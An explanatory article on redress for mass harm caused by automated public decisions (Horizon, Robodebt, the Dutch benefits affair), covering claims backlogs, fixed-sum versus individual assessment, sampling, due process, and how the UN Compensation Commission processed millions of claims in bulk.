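# Redress for mass harm from automated decisions, and the use of AI to decide claims

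## What redress is and why automated errors strain it

Redress means putting right a wrong. The public body or company responsible can correct its decision, refund money, compensate for losses, apologise, or combine these. Courts, tribunals, ombudsmen and complaints departments mostly work one case at a time. A claimant comes forward, produces evidence, and receives a decision on that claim alone.

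Mass harm, which is similar harm to many people from one source, overwhelms this arrangement, and governments and courts have built other institutions to deal with it. A claims facility is an organisation that receives, assesses and pays many claims from one event or legal settlement. A compensation fund is money for a defined group of victims, with rules on who gets how much, and a claims facility may administer it. In online dispute resolution (ODR), the parties use a website or app to negotiate, work with a mediator or receive a decision.

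An appeal starts with a person who believes that a decision about them is wrong. The social security lawyer Terry Carney explains in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) that an Australian tribunal reviewing a benefit decision takes the place of the original official, reconsiders the facts and the law, and replaces a wrong decision with the correct one. This does not change the outcome for other people who received the same wrong decision. A redress scheme starts instead with the source of the harm. Its designers decide which event or system caused the harm, who belongs to the affected group, and what, if anything, each member has to prove. A scheme can therefore reach people who never complained, but people near the boundary of the group will gain or lose depending on where it is drawn.

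Automated decisions, which software makes wholly or mainly by itself, have caused some of the largest recent cases of mass harm by public bodies. Much of the evidence on whether redress works comes from three of these cases, in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands.

### Horizon, Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, in about September 1999. Bugs sometimes put false figures into a branch's accounts, so that it appeared to have lost money that had never existed. The postmasters who ran branches under contract had to cover the apparent loss. The Post Office also prosecuted postmasters and branch staff itself, and offered Horizon's figures as proof that money had gone missing. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the roll-out that the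 software could produce false data, yet for practical purposes the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

The inquiry estimated that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence, and that the compensation schemes had about 10,000 eligible claimants. It added that nobody can say accurately how many people suffered. Postmasters complained almost as soon as the system arrived. The Post Office resisted them until a group of about 555 claimants took it to the High Court and won two judgments in 2019, twenty years after the first installations.

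Robodebt, the popular name for an Australian programme to recover overpaid benefits, relied on one faulty calculation. Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office held income figures for longer periods. The programme's software spread that income evenly over the fortnights, a step known as income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Federal Court of Australia, 2021).

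A simplified example with invented rates shows how averaging can create a false debt. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Spread over 26 fortnights, the annual total of A$26,000 becomes A$1,000 in each, including the thirteen in which the person earned nothing. If the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the person appears to have been entitled to only A$100 a fortnight. The calculation produces a debt of A$6,500, although the person owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady wages, but many people on benefits do not have them.

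The court found that between July 2015 and November 2019 the government unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion of such debts against about 433,000 people, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Carney, drawing on the later Royal Commission, gives a higher count of 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The programme was already facing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's prudential regulator, APRA. In 2018 a law firm told the responsible department that the scheme's legality was doubtful, as Beckie Smith reported for Civil Service World. The government did not stop using averaging as the sole basis for a debt until November 2019, when a legal challenge reached court.

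The Dutch childcare benefits affair was more complex, and software was only one part of it. Dutch law made parents responsible for the accuracy of complicated information about their childcare and income, and officials treated small mistakes as fraud. Parents could be suspected over a late document, DutchNews (2023) reported. Between 2004 and 2019, the tax office stopped suspected parents' benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). From 2013 the tax office also used a risk classification model, a program that scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors. The model counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021).

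Estimates of the number of victims vary and are disputed. Jeni Tennison gives a figure of 26,000 falsely accused parents in *What does the Post Office scandal teach us about data and AI*. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven insiders, reported that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 people who were not victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). The public learned of the affair in 2018, about fourteen years after the first wrongful demands. A parliamentary committee confirmed in December 2020 that the authorities had breached basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

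### What automation changes

When human officials make mistakes, they tend to make different ones. One misreads a payslip and another overlooks an exemption. Appeals can handle these errors fairly well because each is a separate event. A faulty rule in software quickly produces the same error in every case it applies to. According to Carney, Robodebt produced 20,000 new debts a week, whereas officials working by hand had produced 20,000 a year.

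Appeals did little to correct errors on this scale. Carney calculated that about one in every 2,000 wrong Robodebt decisions reached an external tribunal, which would be roughly 400 cases out of 794,000. People had to go through an internal review before they could get to a tribunal. Some won there, but the programme continued. When the department lost at the tribunal's first tier, it did not appeal, which kept the rulings out of public view. A tribunal could rule that the government had miscalculated one person's debt, but the ruling did not necessarily help anyone else.

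Horizon is a less clear example of one fault repeated many times. The High Court of Justice's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists 29 separate items. One bug lasted about five months in 2010, while the judge found that the effects of another ran from 2000 to 2010. One item covers faults that earlier repairs had introduced, and at least five items had no effect on branch accounts. Two postmasters with identical shortfalls might have been affected by different bugs, or one of them by none, since the inquiry accepted that some shortfalls came from ordinary mistakes by branch staff. In all these cases, the Post Office assumed that the figures were right and the postmaster must answer for them. English courts made much the same assumption. Tennison cites Law Commission guidance from 1997 under which courts presumed that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the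 contrary.

To get such evidence, a victim has to suspect the automated system, and many had no reason to. Journalists and campaigners revealed the Dutch risk model only in 2019, years after the tax office began using it. Melissa Heikkila, who reported on the affair for Politico, described one mother who thought her first demand was a big mistake that would soon be sorted out. The public administration scholar Donald Moynihan writes in *Robodebt* that the Australian department's letters left out how it had calculated the debt and which period the debt covered, and gave no telephone number for questions. People who went to the website found a long legal text with a "Next" button at the bottom, and by clicking it they admitted the debt. Those who never replied lost their chance to contest it, and the department took their silence as confirmation that the calculation was right.

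Postmasters knew that they were using a computer, but not how many others were having the same trouble. The Post Office repeatedly told them that they were the only ones, Tennison notes, and they gained real bargaining power only after they found each other and organised. Not knowing about the software's role, or not knowing about the other victims, is enough to make a systematic fault look like private bad luck. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, points out that nobody can contest an automated decision without knowing that an algorithm had a part in it.

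Unequal access to records also makes redress harder. Postmasters defending themselves against prosecution had no access to the system and data behind the charges, according to the Public Law Project. Under Robodebt, the department demanded that people document income from years earlier, which Roger Clarke, in a case study of the programme, describes as requiring them to "prosecute their innocence". Carney points out that government departments already held data showing that many recipients' earnings fluctuated. The Federal Court spoke of a "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between the government and the people it pursued. A redress process that asks claimants for proof will reproduce that asymmetry unless the operator has to disclose its records.

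### Reversing an error for everyone at once

An automated error can be easier to undo because it repeats the same flaw across many cases. When the Australian government conceded that averaging alone could not support a debt, the concession applied to hundreds of thousands of cases. The court declared that debts based solely on averaged income, without other evidence of a steady wage, were invalid, and the government cancelled and refunded them as a group. It could not have done this for 433,000 unrelated clerical errors. Tennison argues from this case that an organisation that causes such damage should have to identify the victims, since it has the data to do so.

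Identifying the people affected is harder in practice than in principle. The department had not labelled Robodebt cases in its files. Carney reports that staff had to find the ones that had gone to the tribunal by searching debt files by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings. Deciding who should be compensated was also difficult. Of about 648,000 people in the class action, some 202,000 received no money from the settlement because officials had worked out their debts from payslips, bank statements and similar records. Some had provided those documents only because a Robodebt notice told them to. The judge thought their claims weak but still found the question troubling.

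An operator can also refuse to correct a known fault. Carney describes similar findings against Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. Its method of assigning earnings to periods caused large swings in payments to people with irregular wages. The British government refused to change the system, saying that rebuilding it would cost too much.

Cancelling a wrong decision repairs only part of the harm it caused. Some Horizon claimants had paid over tens or hundreds of pounds, while others went to prison, became seriously ill or lost everything in bankruptcy. DutchNews reported that social workers in the Netherlands removed more than 1,600 children from families caught up in the affair. Because losses vary this much even when the errors may have been alike, anyone designing a scheme has to choose between a fixed-sum offer, which is a standard payment that ignores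 individual loss, and a full assessment, which measures each claimant's losses from evidence. Full assessment brings back the case-by-case work that a group scheme was meant to avoid.

### From simple software to AI

Little of this software would now count as artificial intelligence. Horizon was an accounting system. Robodebt divided one number by another, and Carney thinks even "automated decision-making" is a stretch, because the government had mostly removed human checks from an existing data-matching process. The Dutch risk model is the exception, since it was a self-learning algorithm, which adjusts itself from past cases without a programmer writing each change. But even Amnesty, in *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), calls the model a small but important part of the affair.

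Redress was hard in these cases because of the volume of decisions, the victims' ignorance and the operator's control of the records. None of these depends on whether a programmer wrote the rule or a model learned it, so the cases are relevant to AI even though bad government played a large part in them. The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blamed the legislature, the executive and the courts alike, and Moynihan traces Robodebt's persistence to political pressure for savings.

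Learned models are likely to make victims harder to identify. People can inspect written code for bugs, as Tennison observes, while models built by machine learning are more opaque. An investigator who read Robodebt's rule could see at once that it would fail for people with irregular earnings, and so knew whom to look for. A learned model may fail on a combination of traits that nobody wrote down. Investigators would then have to infer who was harmed from patterns in the results, which would leave many borderline cases. That is closer to Horizon's scattered bugs than to Robodebt's single calculation, and it would weaken the main advantage that automation offers to redress.

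People harmed by an automated scheme might also lack legal grounds to challenge it. Robodebt ended because it broke the law. Carney doubts that, under the rules in force at the time, a lawful but inaccurate scheme, or one built on a sophisticated machine-learning or large language model, would have ended without a change of government. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions already uses machine learning to pick out benefit claims for fraud checks. The Public Law Project reports that the department has admitted it has only a limited ability to monitor those models for bias.

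The Horizon inquiry recommended that the British government create a standing public body to design and run redress schemes for people whom public bodies have wronged. Such a body would have to consider whether a redress scheme can handle as many people as one faulty system can harm, without missing many of them or harming them again. If there are too many claims for human assessors to decide, it would also have to consider whether claimants can trust AI to help decide them, especially when AI caused the harm.

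## Why claims outrun the capacity to decide them

The trouble with deciding mass claims one at a time is partly arithmetic. A scheme's backlog is the number of claims it has received but not yet decided. From one period to the next it changes like this:

next backlog = current backlog + arrivals − decisions

If 3,000 claims arrive each month and caseworkers decide 2,000, the backlog grows by 1,000 a month. Hiring enough people to decide 3,000 stops the growth, but the backlog shrinks only when decisions exceed arrivals.

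Little's law, a basic result about queues, links a backlog to a waiting time. Little (1961), in *A Proof for the Queuing Formula*, proved that in a steady state the average number of items in a system equals their average arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. Claims in a steady state leave as fast as they arrive, so:

average wait = claims in the system ÷ completion rate

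If a facility always has about 30,000 claims open and completes 10,000 a year, claimants wait three years on average. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains that Little's law, which gives this result, holds because each item adds to both the queue count and its own waiting time while it is in the queue.

Redress schemes seldom reach a steady state, because claims surge after an announcement and dwindle later. Little also proved Little's law for any period that starts and ends with no open claims, as the life of a time-limited scheme does. The equality is then exact however unevenly claims arrive, but it describes the past and cannot be used to forecast. During a surge, dividing the backlog by the completion rate gives the time needed to clear existing claims, but people who apply later may wait longer.

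Little's law holds whatever order caseworkers follow. Putting elderly or ill claimants first changes who waits, but if every claim takes equally long to decide, the average wait stays the same. Deciding quick claims first does lower the average, but people with complicated claims, who may have lost the most, wait longer. An operator can apply the law to each type of claim separately, and publishing those figures would show long waits that an overall average can hide.

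### How low take-up hides a shortage of staff

Suppose a faulty system makes 500,000 wrong decisions, each about a different person (all figures here are invented). Take-up, the share of eligible people who claim, is 20%, so 100,000 people apply. Each claim takes six hours to decide, so the claims need 600,000 hours of work. The scheme has 100 caseworkers who each work 1,500 hours a year, or 150,000 hours in total. They can decide 25,000 claims a year, so the work takes four years. If everyone applies on the opening day, the average claimant waits two years and the last waits four.

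At full take-up, the same staff would face three million hours of work, which would take them 20 years, and the average wait would be ten years. An operator that plans only for the claims it expects will not notice this. The four-year programme looks slow but manageable because 400,000 people have not claimed. An outreach campaign that doubled take-up to 40% would also double the programme's length to eight years, so judging a scheme by its waiting times alone gives its managers a reason not to look for missing claimants.

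Australia's tribunals never received all the cases Robodebt could have produced, for the same reason. Carney reports that the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced an earlier tribunal in October 2024, finalised 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025. At that pace, hearing one case for each of the 526,000 people with false debts would take about 85 years.

Operators of compensation schemes rarely know how many claimants to expect. *Lessons learned* (2024), a review of such schemes by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found that a reasonably complete list of eligible people seldom exists. In 2019 the Home Office expected 11,500 claims to its Windrush scheme, for lawful residents who had suffered because they could not prove their immigration status. It had received 8,164 by March 2024, and more than 70% of claims came after the original closing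 date. Several groups told the auditors that people feared the Home Office would use a claim to question their right to stay. The shortfall was therefore poor evidence that fewer people had suffered than expected.

Adding staff can work. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, received 1.3 million complaints about mis-sold payment protection insurance and grew from about 1,000 staff to about 4,000. In the invented example, a fourfold increase would cut the 20 years to five, ignoring time for recruitment and training. But the National Audit Office points out that the ombudsman could adjust its own funding model to pay for the expansion, which central government bodies cannot do in the same way.

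### Full assessment or a fixed sum

A scheme can also spend less time on each claim. Australia faced this choice over income apportionment, a much larger problem than Robodebt. From at least the early 1990s until December 2020, officials reviewing benefits often had payslips that showed total earnings but not which days the person had earned them. They spread the total evenly over the pay period, which could put some earnings in the wrong benefit fortnight. The law generally did not allow this method. Klapdor's *Miscalculation*, an Australian Parliamentary Library briefing, gives a hypothetical case in which someone entitled to A$526.50 over two fortnights appears entitled to only A$463.80, creating a debt of A$62.70.

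The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025) estimates that income apportionment may have affected 5.5 million debts, which about three million people hold or once held. Officials can identify the affected debts only by reviewing each one by hand. If each review took six hours, an invented figure, the work would occupy 22,000 caseworkers for a year. The department concluded that recalculating the historical debts was not feasible. The Office of Impact Analysis, which reviews such papers for the government, rated this one "adequate" but wanted more detailed figures on costs and benefits.

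Parliament then created a scheme of standard payments. Under the Department of Social Services' *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*, people receive a one-off payment for each affected debt, and Klapdor puts the maximum at A$600. The same legislation retrospectively validated past calculations, so claimants lost an argument about what they had lawfully owed. Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, calls the payment amount arbitrary. The payment may still be a good deal for many people. When officials recalculated a sample of debts, the median change was less than A$100, and about a third of the debts went up, so full assessment would have left some victims of the error owing more.

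A fixed sum saves assessment costs and time, but it overpays some people and underpays others. The size of each effect depends on how much losses vary. Of the 100,000 invented claimants, 80,000 might have lost £1,000 each and the other 20,000 might have lost £10,000 each. The scheme offers everyone £2,000 immediately and fully assesses the claims of those who refuse it. If all claimants know their losses and can afford to wait, the 80,000 accept and the 20,000 refuse. Staff then finish in less than ten months, instead of the four years needed to assess everyone fully.

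The scheme overpays by £80 million in total. If an hour of assessment costs £50, it saves £24 million in staff time, leaving a net cost of £56 million. Claimants together avoid about 192,000 years of waiting, so the fixed sum is worth offering if sparing one person a year's wait is worth roughly £290 or more.

When a scheme offers a fixed sum without the option of full assessment, its operator has to decide how much worse it is to underpay than to overpay. Suppose a pound of underpayment counts as three times as bad as a pound of overpayment. Raising the fixed sum by a pound adds to the overpayment of everyone whose loss is below it and reduces the underpayment of everyone whose loss is above it. These effects balance when three times as many claimants have losses below the sum as above it, so the best fixed sum by this measure fully covers 75% of claimants.

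Someone with a £10,000 loss and overdue rent may take £2,000 today because a proper assessment is years away. Long delays therefore lead the people who most need the money to accept too little. Interim payments can ease this pressure. According to the National Audit Office, the Windrush scheme tries to pay its minimum award of £10,000 as soon as a claimant passes essential eligibility checks. Even the simplest offer requires such checks, because caseworkers who no longer measure the loss must still establish that the system harmed the person.

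Tariffs, which set an amount for each type or severity of harm, fall between full assessment and one flat payment. The British government's 2024 proposal for victims of infected blood combined a core tariff award with a supplementary award for people who could document higher losses. This concentrates assessment on the claims where it is likely to change the payment most. Later audits of British schemes measured how much time fixed sums saved.

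### Deciding many claims from a sample

Statistical sampling offers a way to learn about all claims by assessing a few. If investigators pick n cases at random and find that a share p has some feature, the standard error of that estimate is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Services Australia, the benefits agency, examined a sample of 970 debts, which indicated that apportionment had affected about 63%, according to the Department of Social Services. The standard error is √(0.63 × 0.37 ÷ 970), or about 1.6 percentage points, and in about 95% of random samples the true share is within roughly two standard errors of the estimate. If this sample was random, the true share was probably between 60% and 66%, or 3.3 million to 3.6 million of the 5.5 million debts.

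The department called the agency's sampling "exploratory", and the formula does not account for biased selection or missing records. In the samples that Klapdor describes, officials could recalculate only a small proportion of cases, and people with surviving payslips may have had steadier jobs than the rest. The 63% is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how much money the error cost people.

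The standard error of an estimated average loss is the standard deviation of the losses divided by √n. Suppose caseworkers fully assess a random 400 of the invented 100,000 claims, this time with an average loss of £2,000 and a standard deviation of £3,000. The standard error is £3,000 ÷ 20, or £150, so the estimated average is accurate to within about £300. The work takes each of the 100 caseworkers only 24 hours. The operator now has a good idea of the total bill, but if it pays everyone £2,000, many payments will be wrong by thousands of pounds. A larger sample would make the estimated average more precise, but people's losses would vary just as much. Sampling can reduce the individual errors only if the operator divides claimants into groups with similar losses and samples each group.

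Lawyers object that each person is owed a decision on their own case. A woman who lost her home has a claim to compensation for that home, and paying her an accurate average for people like her does not settle that claim. Defendants also object because they may want to show that a particular claimant lost nothing. The US Supreme Court accepted the defendant's objection in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), a discrimination case, when it rejected what it called "Trial by Formula", a plan to decide a sample of employees' claims and extrapolate the result to the rest.

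The objection is strongest when a sample replaces an individual decision that a claimant could have had. A right to a hearing in 20 years may be worth less than an average payment now. Individual decisions also contain errors. Two caseworkers can value the same loss differently, and averaging over many cases removes some of that inconsistency. Sampling to set a budget, or to make an offer that claimants can refuse, leaves their right to an individual decision intact. Large claims facilities have used sampling in several of these ways.

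### How much procedure a person is owed

American courts answer this question with a test that resembles the arithmetic of fixed sums. In 1972, after reviewing medical reports and a questionnaire, the US government decided to stop George Eldridge's disability benefits. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). It weighed his interest in the benefits, the risk of a wrong decision and how much extra safeguards would probably reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

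Under a common simplified test, a safeguard is justified when the reduction in the chance of error, multiplied by the harm of an error, exceeds the safeguard's cost. The test therefore supports simple procedures for small losses and more careful procedures for severe ones. Suppose an oral hearing costs £300 and lowers the chance of a wrong refusal from 15% to 10%. For a claim worth £2,000, the expected benefit is £100, so the claimant gets no hearing. For a claim worth £200,000, the expected benefit is £10,000, so the hearing is justified.

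In a mass scheme, each safeguard also burdens other claimants. Spending one more hour on each of the 100,000 hypothetical claims would make the last person wait eight months longer. The justices noted a similar problem when they said that money for extra procedure might come out of the pockets of deserving claimants.

The test needs a reliable error rate, which is hard to get when few people challenge decisions. In Eldridge's case the parties proposed figures from 3.3% to 58.6%. The high figure counted reversals as a share of decisions appealed to a hearing, and the low one counted them as a share of all decisions. A low overall reversal rate may mean that officials are accurate, or that people who were wronged have given up. Robodebt would have looked nearly perfect if measured by reversals among all decisions, because only about one wrong decision in 2,000 reached a tribunal.

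Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar of administrative law, criticised the decision soon afterwards for treating procedure mainly as a means to accurate results. People also value a hearing because it treats them with dignity and lets them take part in decisions about their lives. In *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a study of the same disability programme, Mashaw described three ways in which an agency can be just. Under bureaucratic rationality, officials carry out a programme accurately at the lowest combined cost of errors and administration. Under professional treatment, experts look at the whole person and decide what would help. Under moral judgment, a neutral decision-maker hears both sides and decides who deserves what.

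Each of Mashaw's three ideals would produce a different redress scheme. Under bureaucratic rationality, an administrator would favour tariffs, clear instructions and random checks on decisions. Under professional treatment, a caseworker could arrange debt advice or medical care as well as money. Under moral judgment, there would be a hearing at which the victim is believed and someone accepts blame. Mashaw thought that more of one ideal usually meant less of another. This explains why a scheme can pay quickly and correctly and still leave claimants feeling that nobody listened.

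Mashaw defended bureaucratic rationality as a serious form of justice because good supervision can protect the many people who never appeal. Carney replies that relying on managers takes "heroic optimism" that a bureaucracy will correct itself. Robodebt supports Carney's view, since its managers had much stronger reasons to count savings than to count errors. Without independent audits, an agency can apply a bad rule very efficiently.

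### Simplify, automate or correct without claims

People who design redress have three main answers to the problem of scale, and the most familiar is to simplify the scheme. Its defenders can argue that full assessment often cannot be as accurate as intended, because old evidence disappears. Britain's Ministry of Defence destroyed most of its remaining records of police investigations into decriminalised sexual offences in 2010 and 2011, years before the government agreed to compensate LGBT veterans. If assessors demand documents in such a case, their decisions will depend on which records survived. The independent review behind that scheme suggested that officials accept a veteran's evidence unless they can disprove it. The National Audit Office warns that requiring less proof may lead to more mistaken payments. That risk is worth accepting when losses are fairly similar, but a simple scheme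 will badly underpay people who suffered unusual harm unless they can ask for more.

Supporters of automation want to keep individual assessment but reduce the staff time it takes. In the hypothetical case of 500,000 claims, if software prepared each claim so that a caseworker needed one hour instead of six, the staff could decide them all in three years and four months. Neither fixed sums nor sampling can give every victim a decision based on their own losses at that speed. Supporters also point out that one program can produce errors far faster than people can review them, so manual review will always be behind. Software can apply one standard to every claim, and investigators who find a mistake can rerun the cases.

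During the insurance complaints, the Financial Ombudsman Service took six weeks to build a tool to support its caseworkers. But it also quadrupled its staff, so this does not show how much the tool contributed. Human checking limits the time a tool can save. If a caseworker needs two hours to check a result properly, the scheme cannot spend less than two hours on each claim without weakening the check. A tool with a systematic flaw would also repeat the original injustice against the people seeking redress.

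Faster decisions would not have solved the apportionment problem either. Most payslips did not show daily earnings, as Carney explains, so neither a caseworker nor a program could work out the right answer from them. The benefits agency had the power to demand details from employers but chose not to use it routinely. When missing evidence holds up claims, automation helps only if it can find records that people could not.

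The third answer is to prevent errors and to correct the rest without waiting for claims. This reduces arrivals in the backlog equation. It also helps people who are ill, frightened or unaware that anything went wrong, and the organisation that made the error has to find it. Australia's government raised the threshold for waiving small, accidental debts to A$250, which Gallagher and Plibersek (2025) expected to cancel or prevent about 1.2 million debts in a year (*Delivering a Fairer, More Efficient Social Security System*). A claims process could hardly have handled that many. But a waiver helps only people who still owe money, and victims of apportionment had already repaid about 97% of the affected debts.

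Carney makes the fullest argument for this approach. He contends that remedies for individual grievances do not reach systemic harm, and in his lecture he compares relying on individual appeals to fighting a plague of grasshoppers with a child's popgun. He reasons that few victims get as far as a tribunal, and that a ruling for one of them helps the others only if it leads to action for everyone, which the government may resist in order to keep the savings.

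Australia has since made appeals more useful. The new tribunal can publish important rulings and refer systemic problems to ministers and an oversight council. Agencies then have three months to report on what they have done. Carney welcomes these changes but considers them insufficient. The first problem the tribunal referred was apportionment, and the council declined to hold an inquiry. The tribunal did not detect that software kept cancelling unemployment payments automatically after a 2022 law made cancellation discretionary.

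Individual cases can still alert officials to a wider problem. Tribunal rulings in early 2021, along with questions in the Senate, drew their attention to the apportionment error. But recovery of affected debts continued until October 2023, and the government did not announce its payment scheme until August 2025. A few appeals were enough to expose a problem affecting millions of debts, but they could not repair it. This is a narrower version of Carney's claim, and easier to defend than saying that appeals do not matter.

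Carney wants a regulator with enforcement powers, and checks for harm that do not depend on complaints. He is less hopeful about consulting the public before a system starts, because governments do not announce measures that promise large savings before the budget. Robodebt, for example, promised savings of A$4 billion or more. He suggests launching such systems as trials, so that officials can still change them.

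An agency can automatically refund a debt from its own records, but those records will not show that someone sold a car to pay it, lost a job or stopped seeing a doctor. People who suffered such losses will still have to come forward and explain them, and someone will have to decide what they are owed.

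## How large claims facilities processed claims in bulk

The UN Security Council set up the United Nations Compensation Commission in 1991 to pay for losses from Iraq's invasion and occupation of Kuwait. Gaffey (2022), in *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council*, reported that the Commission resolved almost 2.7 million claims and awarded $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants. No international body had ever dealt with so many claims. The awards came to about 15% of the $352 billion requested. The Commission finished deciding claims in 2005 and made its last payment in January 2022. At its busiest it had more than 300 staff, mostly lawyers, accountants and loss adjusters. Nineteen panels of outside experts, called commissioners, recommended awards to a council of governments. Running the Commission cost $426 million, less than 1% of the awards.

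The Commission began with an advantage that few victims of a faulty computer system have had. The Security Council had declared Iraq liable, and Iraq accepted this, so claimants had to show only that they had suffered a loss as a direct result of the invasion. The money came from a share of Iraq's oil exports, at first up to 30%. Governments filed nearly all the claims on behalf of their citizens, and the Commission sorted them by type and size before anyone assessed them. Gaffey gives the results for each category:

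| Category | Claims covered | Successful claims | Awarded | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Departure from Iraq or Kuwait | 852,499 | $3.1 billion | Fixed sum, computer matching |
| B | Serious injury, or death of a close relative | 3,935 | $13 million | Fixed sum, individual review |
| C | Individual losses up to $100,000 | 672,519 | $5.2 billion | Samples, formulas, statistical models |
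| D | Individual losses above $100,000 | 10,673 | $3.5 billion | Individual review |
| E | Losses of companies | 3,703 | $26.4 billion | Individual review |
| F | Losses of governments and international organisations | 290 | $14.1 billion | Individual review |

Categories A and C, where the Commission relied mainly on bulk methods, produced 99% of the successful claims but only 16% of the money.

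### Matching claims against travel records

Anyone who had left Iraq or Kuwait between 2 August 1990 and 2 March 1991 could claim $2,500, or $5,000 for a family. Those who agreed not to file any other claims could ask for $4,000, or $8,000 for a family. Claimants had to document the fact and date of their departure, but not the amount they had lost.

Many had fled without papers, so the Commission collected proof itself. Thirty governments and two international organisations supplied passenger lists, border registers, airline invoices, refugee camp rosters and similar records. Even Iraq handed over a database of foreigners who had left. According to the UN Compensation Commission's *Letter dated 3 November 1994 from the President of the Governing Council* (1994), processing then went as follows:

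1. Governments entered their citizens' claims into software from the Commission and sent them in on diskettes.
2. A program set aside claims with faulty codes, claims by Iraqi nationals, and possible duplicates, which it found by comparing names, passport numbers, nationalities and years of birth.
3. Three commissioners examined the travel records and decided which ones proved departure in the right period. If a substantial number of people on a list had clearly left, they assumed that everyone on it had.
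4. A program searched the records for each claimant. A match with an accepted record was enough for an award, and the panel did not need to open the paper file.
5. For claims without a full match, the rules allowed the panel to check a sample and investigate further where necessary.

The council approved the first 53,845 claims in October 1994. Computer matching had verified more than 99% of them, but staff had assembled this batch mainly from claims that matched, so the figure does not show how often matching worked across all of the roughly 900,000 claims.

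Robodebt treated a mismatch between two sets of records as a debt unless the person could disprove it. The Commission used a match to support a claim, and ran another check when a match failed. Some claimants had misread the form and entered the date they first left home to live in Kuwait or Iraq. The panel still accepted their claims if the travel records showed that they had fled during the right period.

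### Formulas, samples and a statistical model

Claims for losses of up to $100,000 were harder to process because one claim could combine more than 20 kinds of damage. In 1996 the panel counted about 430,000 such claims, according to the UN Compensation Commission's *Letter dated 6 June 1996 from the President of the Governing Council* (1996). About 165,000 of them came with some seven million pages. *Humanitarian considerations in the work of the United Nations Compensation Commission* (Wooldridge and Elias, 2003) gives a later figure of about 1.7 million claims. Claimants had to provide the "reasonable minimum" of evidence, and ordinarily less for claims below $20,000.

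The panel used a first batch of 2,873 claims to work out general rules. It then applied them by computer to 62,337 more claims that contained only common types of loss. For a car, a claimant from outside Kuwait had to state the make or model, the registration or vehicle number, and the original price or value. The panel then awarded the lowest of the sum claimed, the original price, and the figure in a standard valuation table.

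For lost wages, the panel multiplied monthly pay by seven, so someone who had earned $500 a month received $3,500. The panel also capped awards at the amount claimed, but only for people who had earned more than $750 a month. Someone who had earned $1,000 a month received $7,000 or the amount they had claimed, whichever was lower. The panel exempted lower earners from the cap because many of them had struggled to describe their losses on the form. Before the cap was applied, the formula reduced the total claimed for lost income by about 47%.

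The panel used random samples to decide claims for the mental anguish of hiding from Iraqi forces or being held hostage. Staff checked sampled claims from Kuwaitis and from citizens of mostly rich countries. After seeing the results, the panel decided to pay everyone in these groups who had made such a claim, according to the number of days stated on the form. The panel thus used the sample to decide whether other people qualified, rather than only to set a budget, so a false claim in a mostly truthful group would have succeeded.

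For household goods and the costs of fleeing, the panel used regression, a statistical method that estimates how an amount varies with other characteristics. The model predicted what a person in given circumstances would typically claim, and the award was:

award = the lower of the amount claimed and the amount predicted

The rule could reduce a claim but never increase it. If the model predicted $8,000 for two people with similar circumstances, and one claimed $6,000 and the other $15,000, they would receive $6,000 and $8,000, even if the second had lost $15,000. The model was also based on claimed amounts, which may have differed from actual losses. If an entire group exaggerated, its predicted amounts would rise. The panel checked samples of the evidence and found that at least 90% of claimants had attached something besides the form, but an attachment alone does not prove the amount claimed.

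Many of these awards were in effect automated decisions. The commissioners approved the rules before software applied them, outside statisticians reviewed the model, and the Commission published a technical description of it. Robodebt received no comparable scrutiny before it started. However, claimants at the Commission could not appeal.

### Delays, duplicate payments and Iraq's right to reply

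The Commission approved many claims long before it could pay them, because Iraq at first declined to sell oil on the UN's terms and exports under a new agreement began only in December 1996. To pay the injury and death claims that year, the Commission used a large part of its operating budget and nearly ran out of money, Wooldridge and Elias report. It then gave every successful claimant in the three urgent categories up to $2,500 before paying companies or governments anything. It finished paying the regular claims for departure and smaller losses in September 2000, ten years after the invasion. The panel for departure claims had recommended interest for the delay, but the council decided in 2005 not to pay any, largely for lack of funds.

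*Reflections on the United Nations Compensation Commission experience* points out that fast processing also left Iraq with less opportunity to challenge claims. Iraq received quarterly summaries and had 30 days to comment on the urgent categories. In larger cases, panels could send it the files and hold oral hearings. *Due process in international mass claims* argues that mass claims bodies cannot simply copy the procedures of an individual trial, but still need some form of due process to be seen as fair. The Commission's arrangement is easier to defend for a $2,500 departure claim backed by a travel record than for an award based on a model.

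Claimants could not appeal, and more than a million claims brought no award. The council could return claims to the commissioners for further review, but Gaffey reports that it never did.

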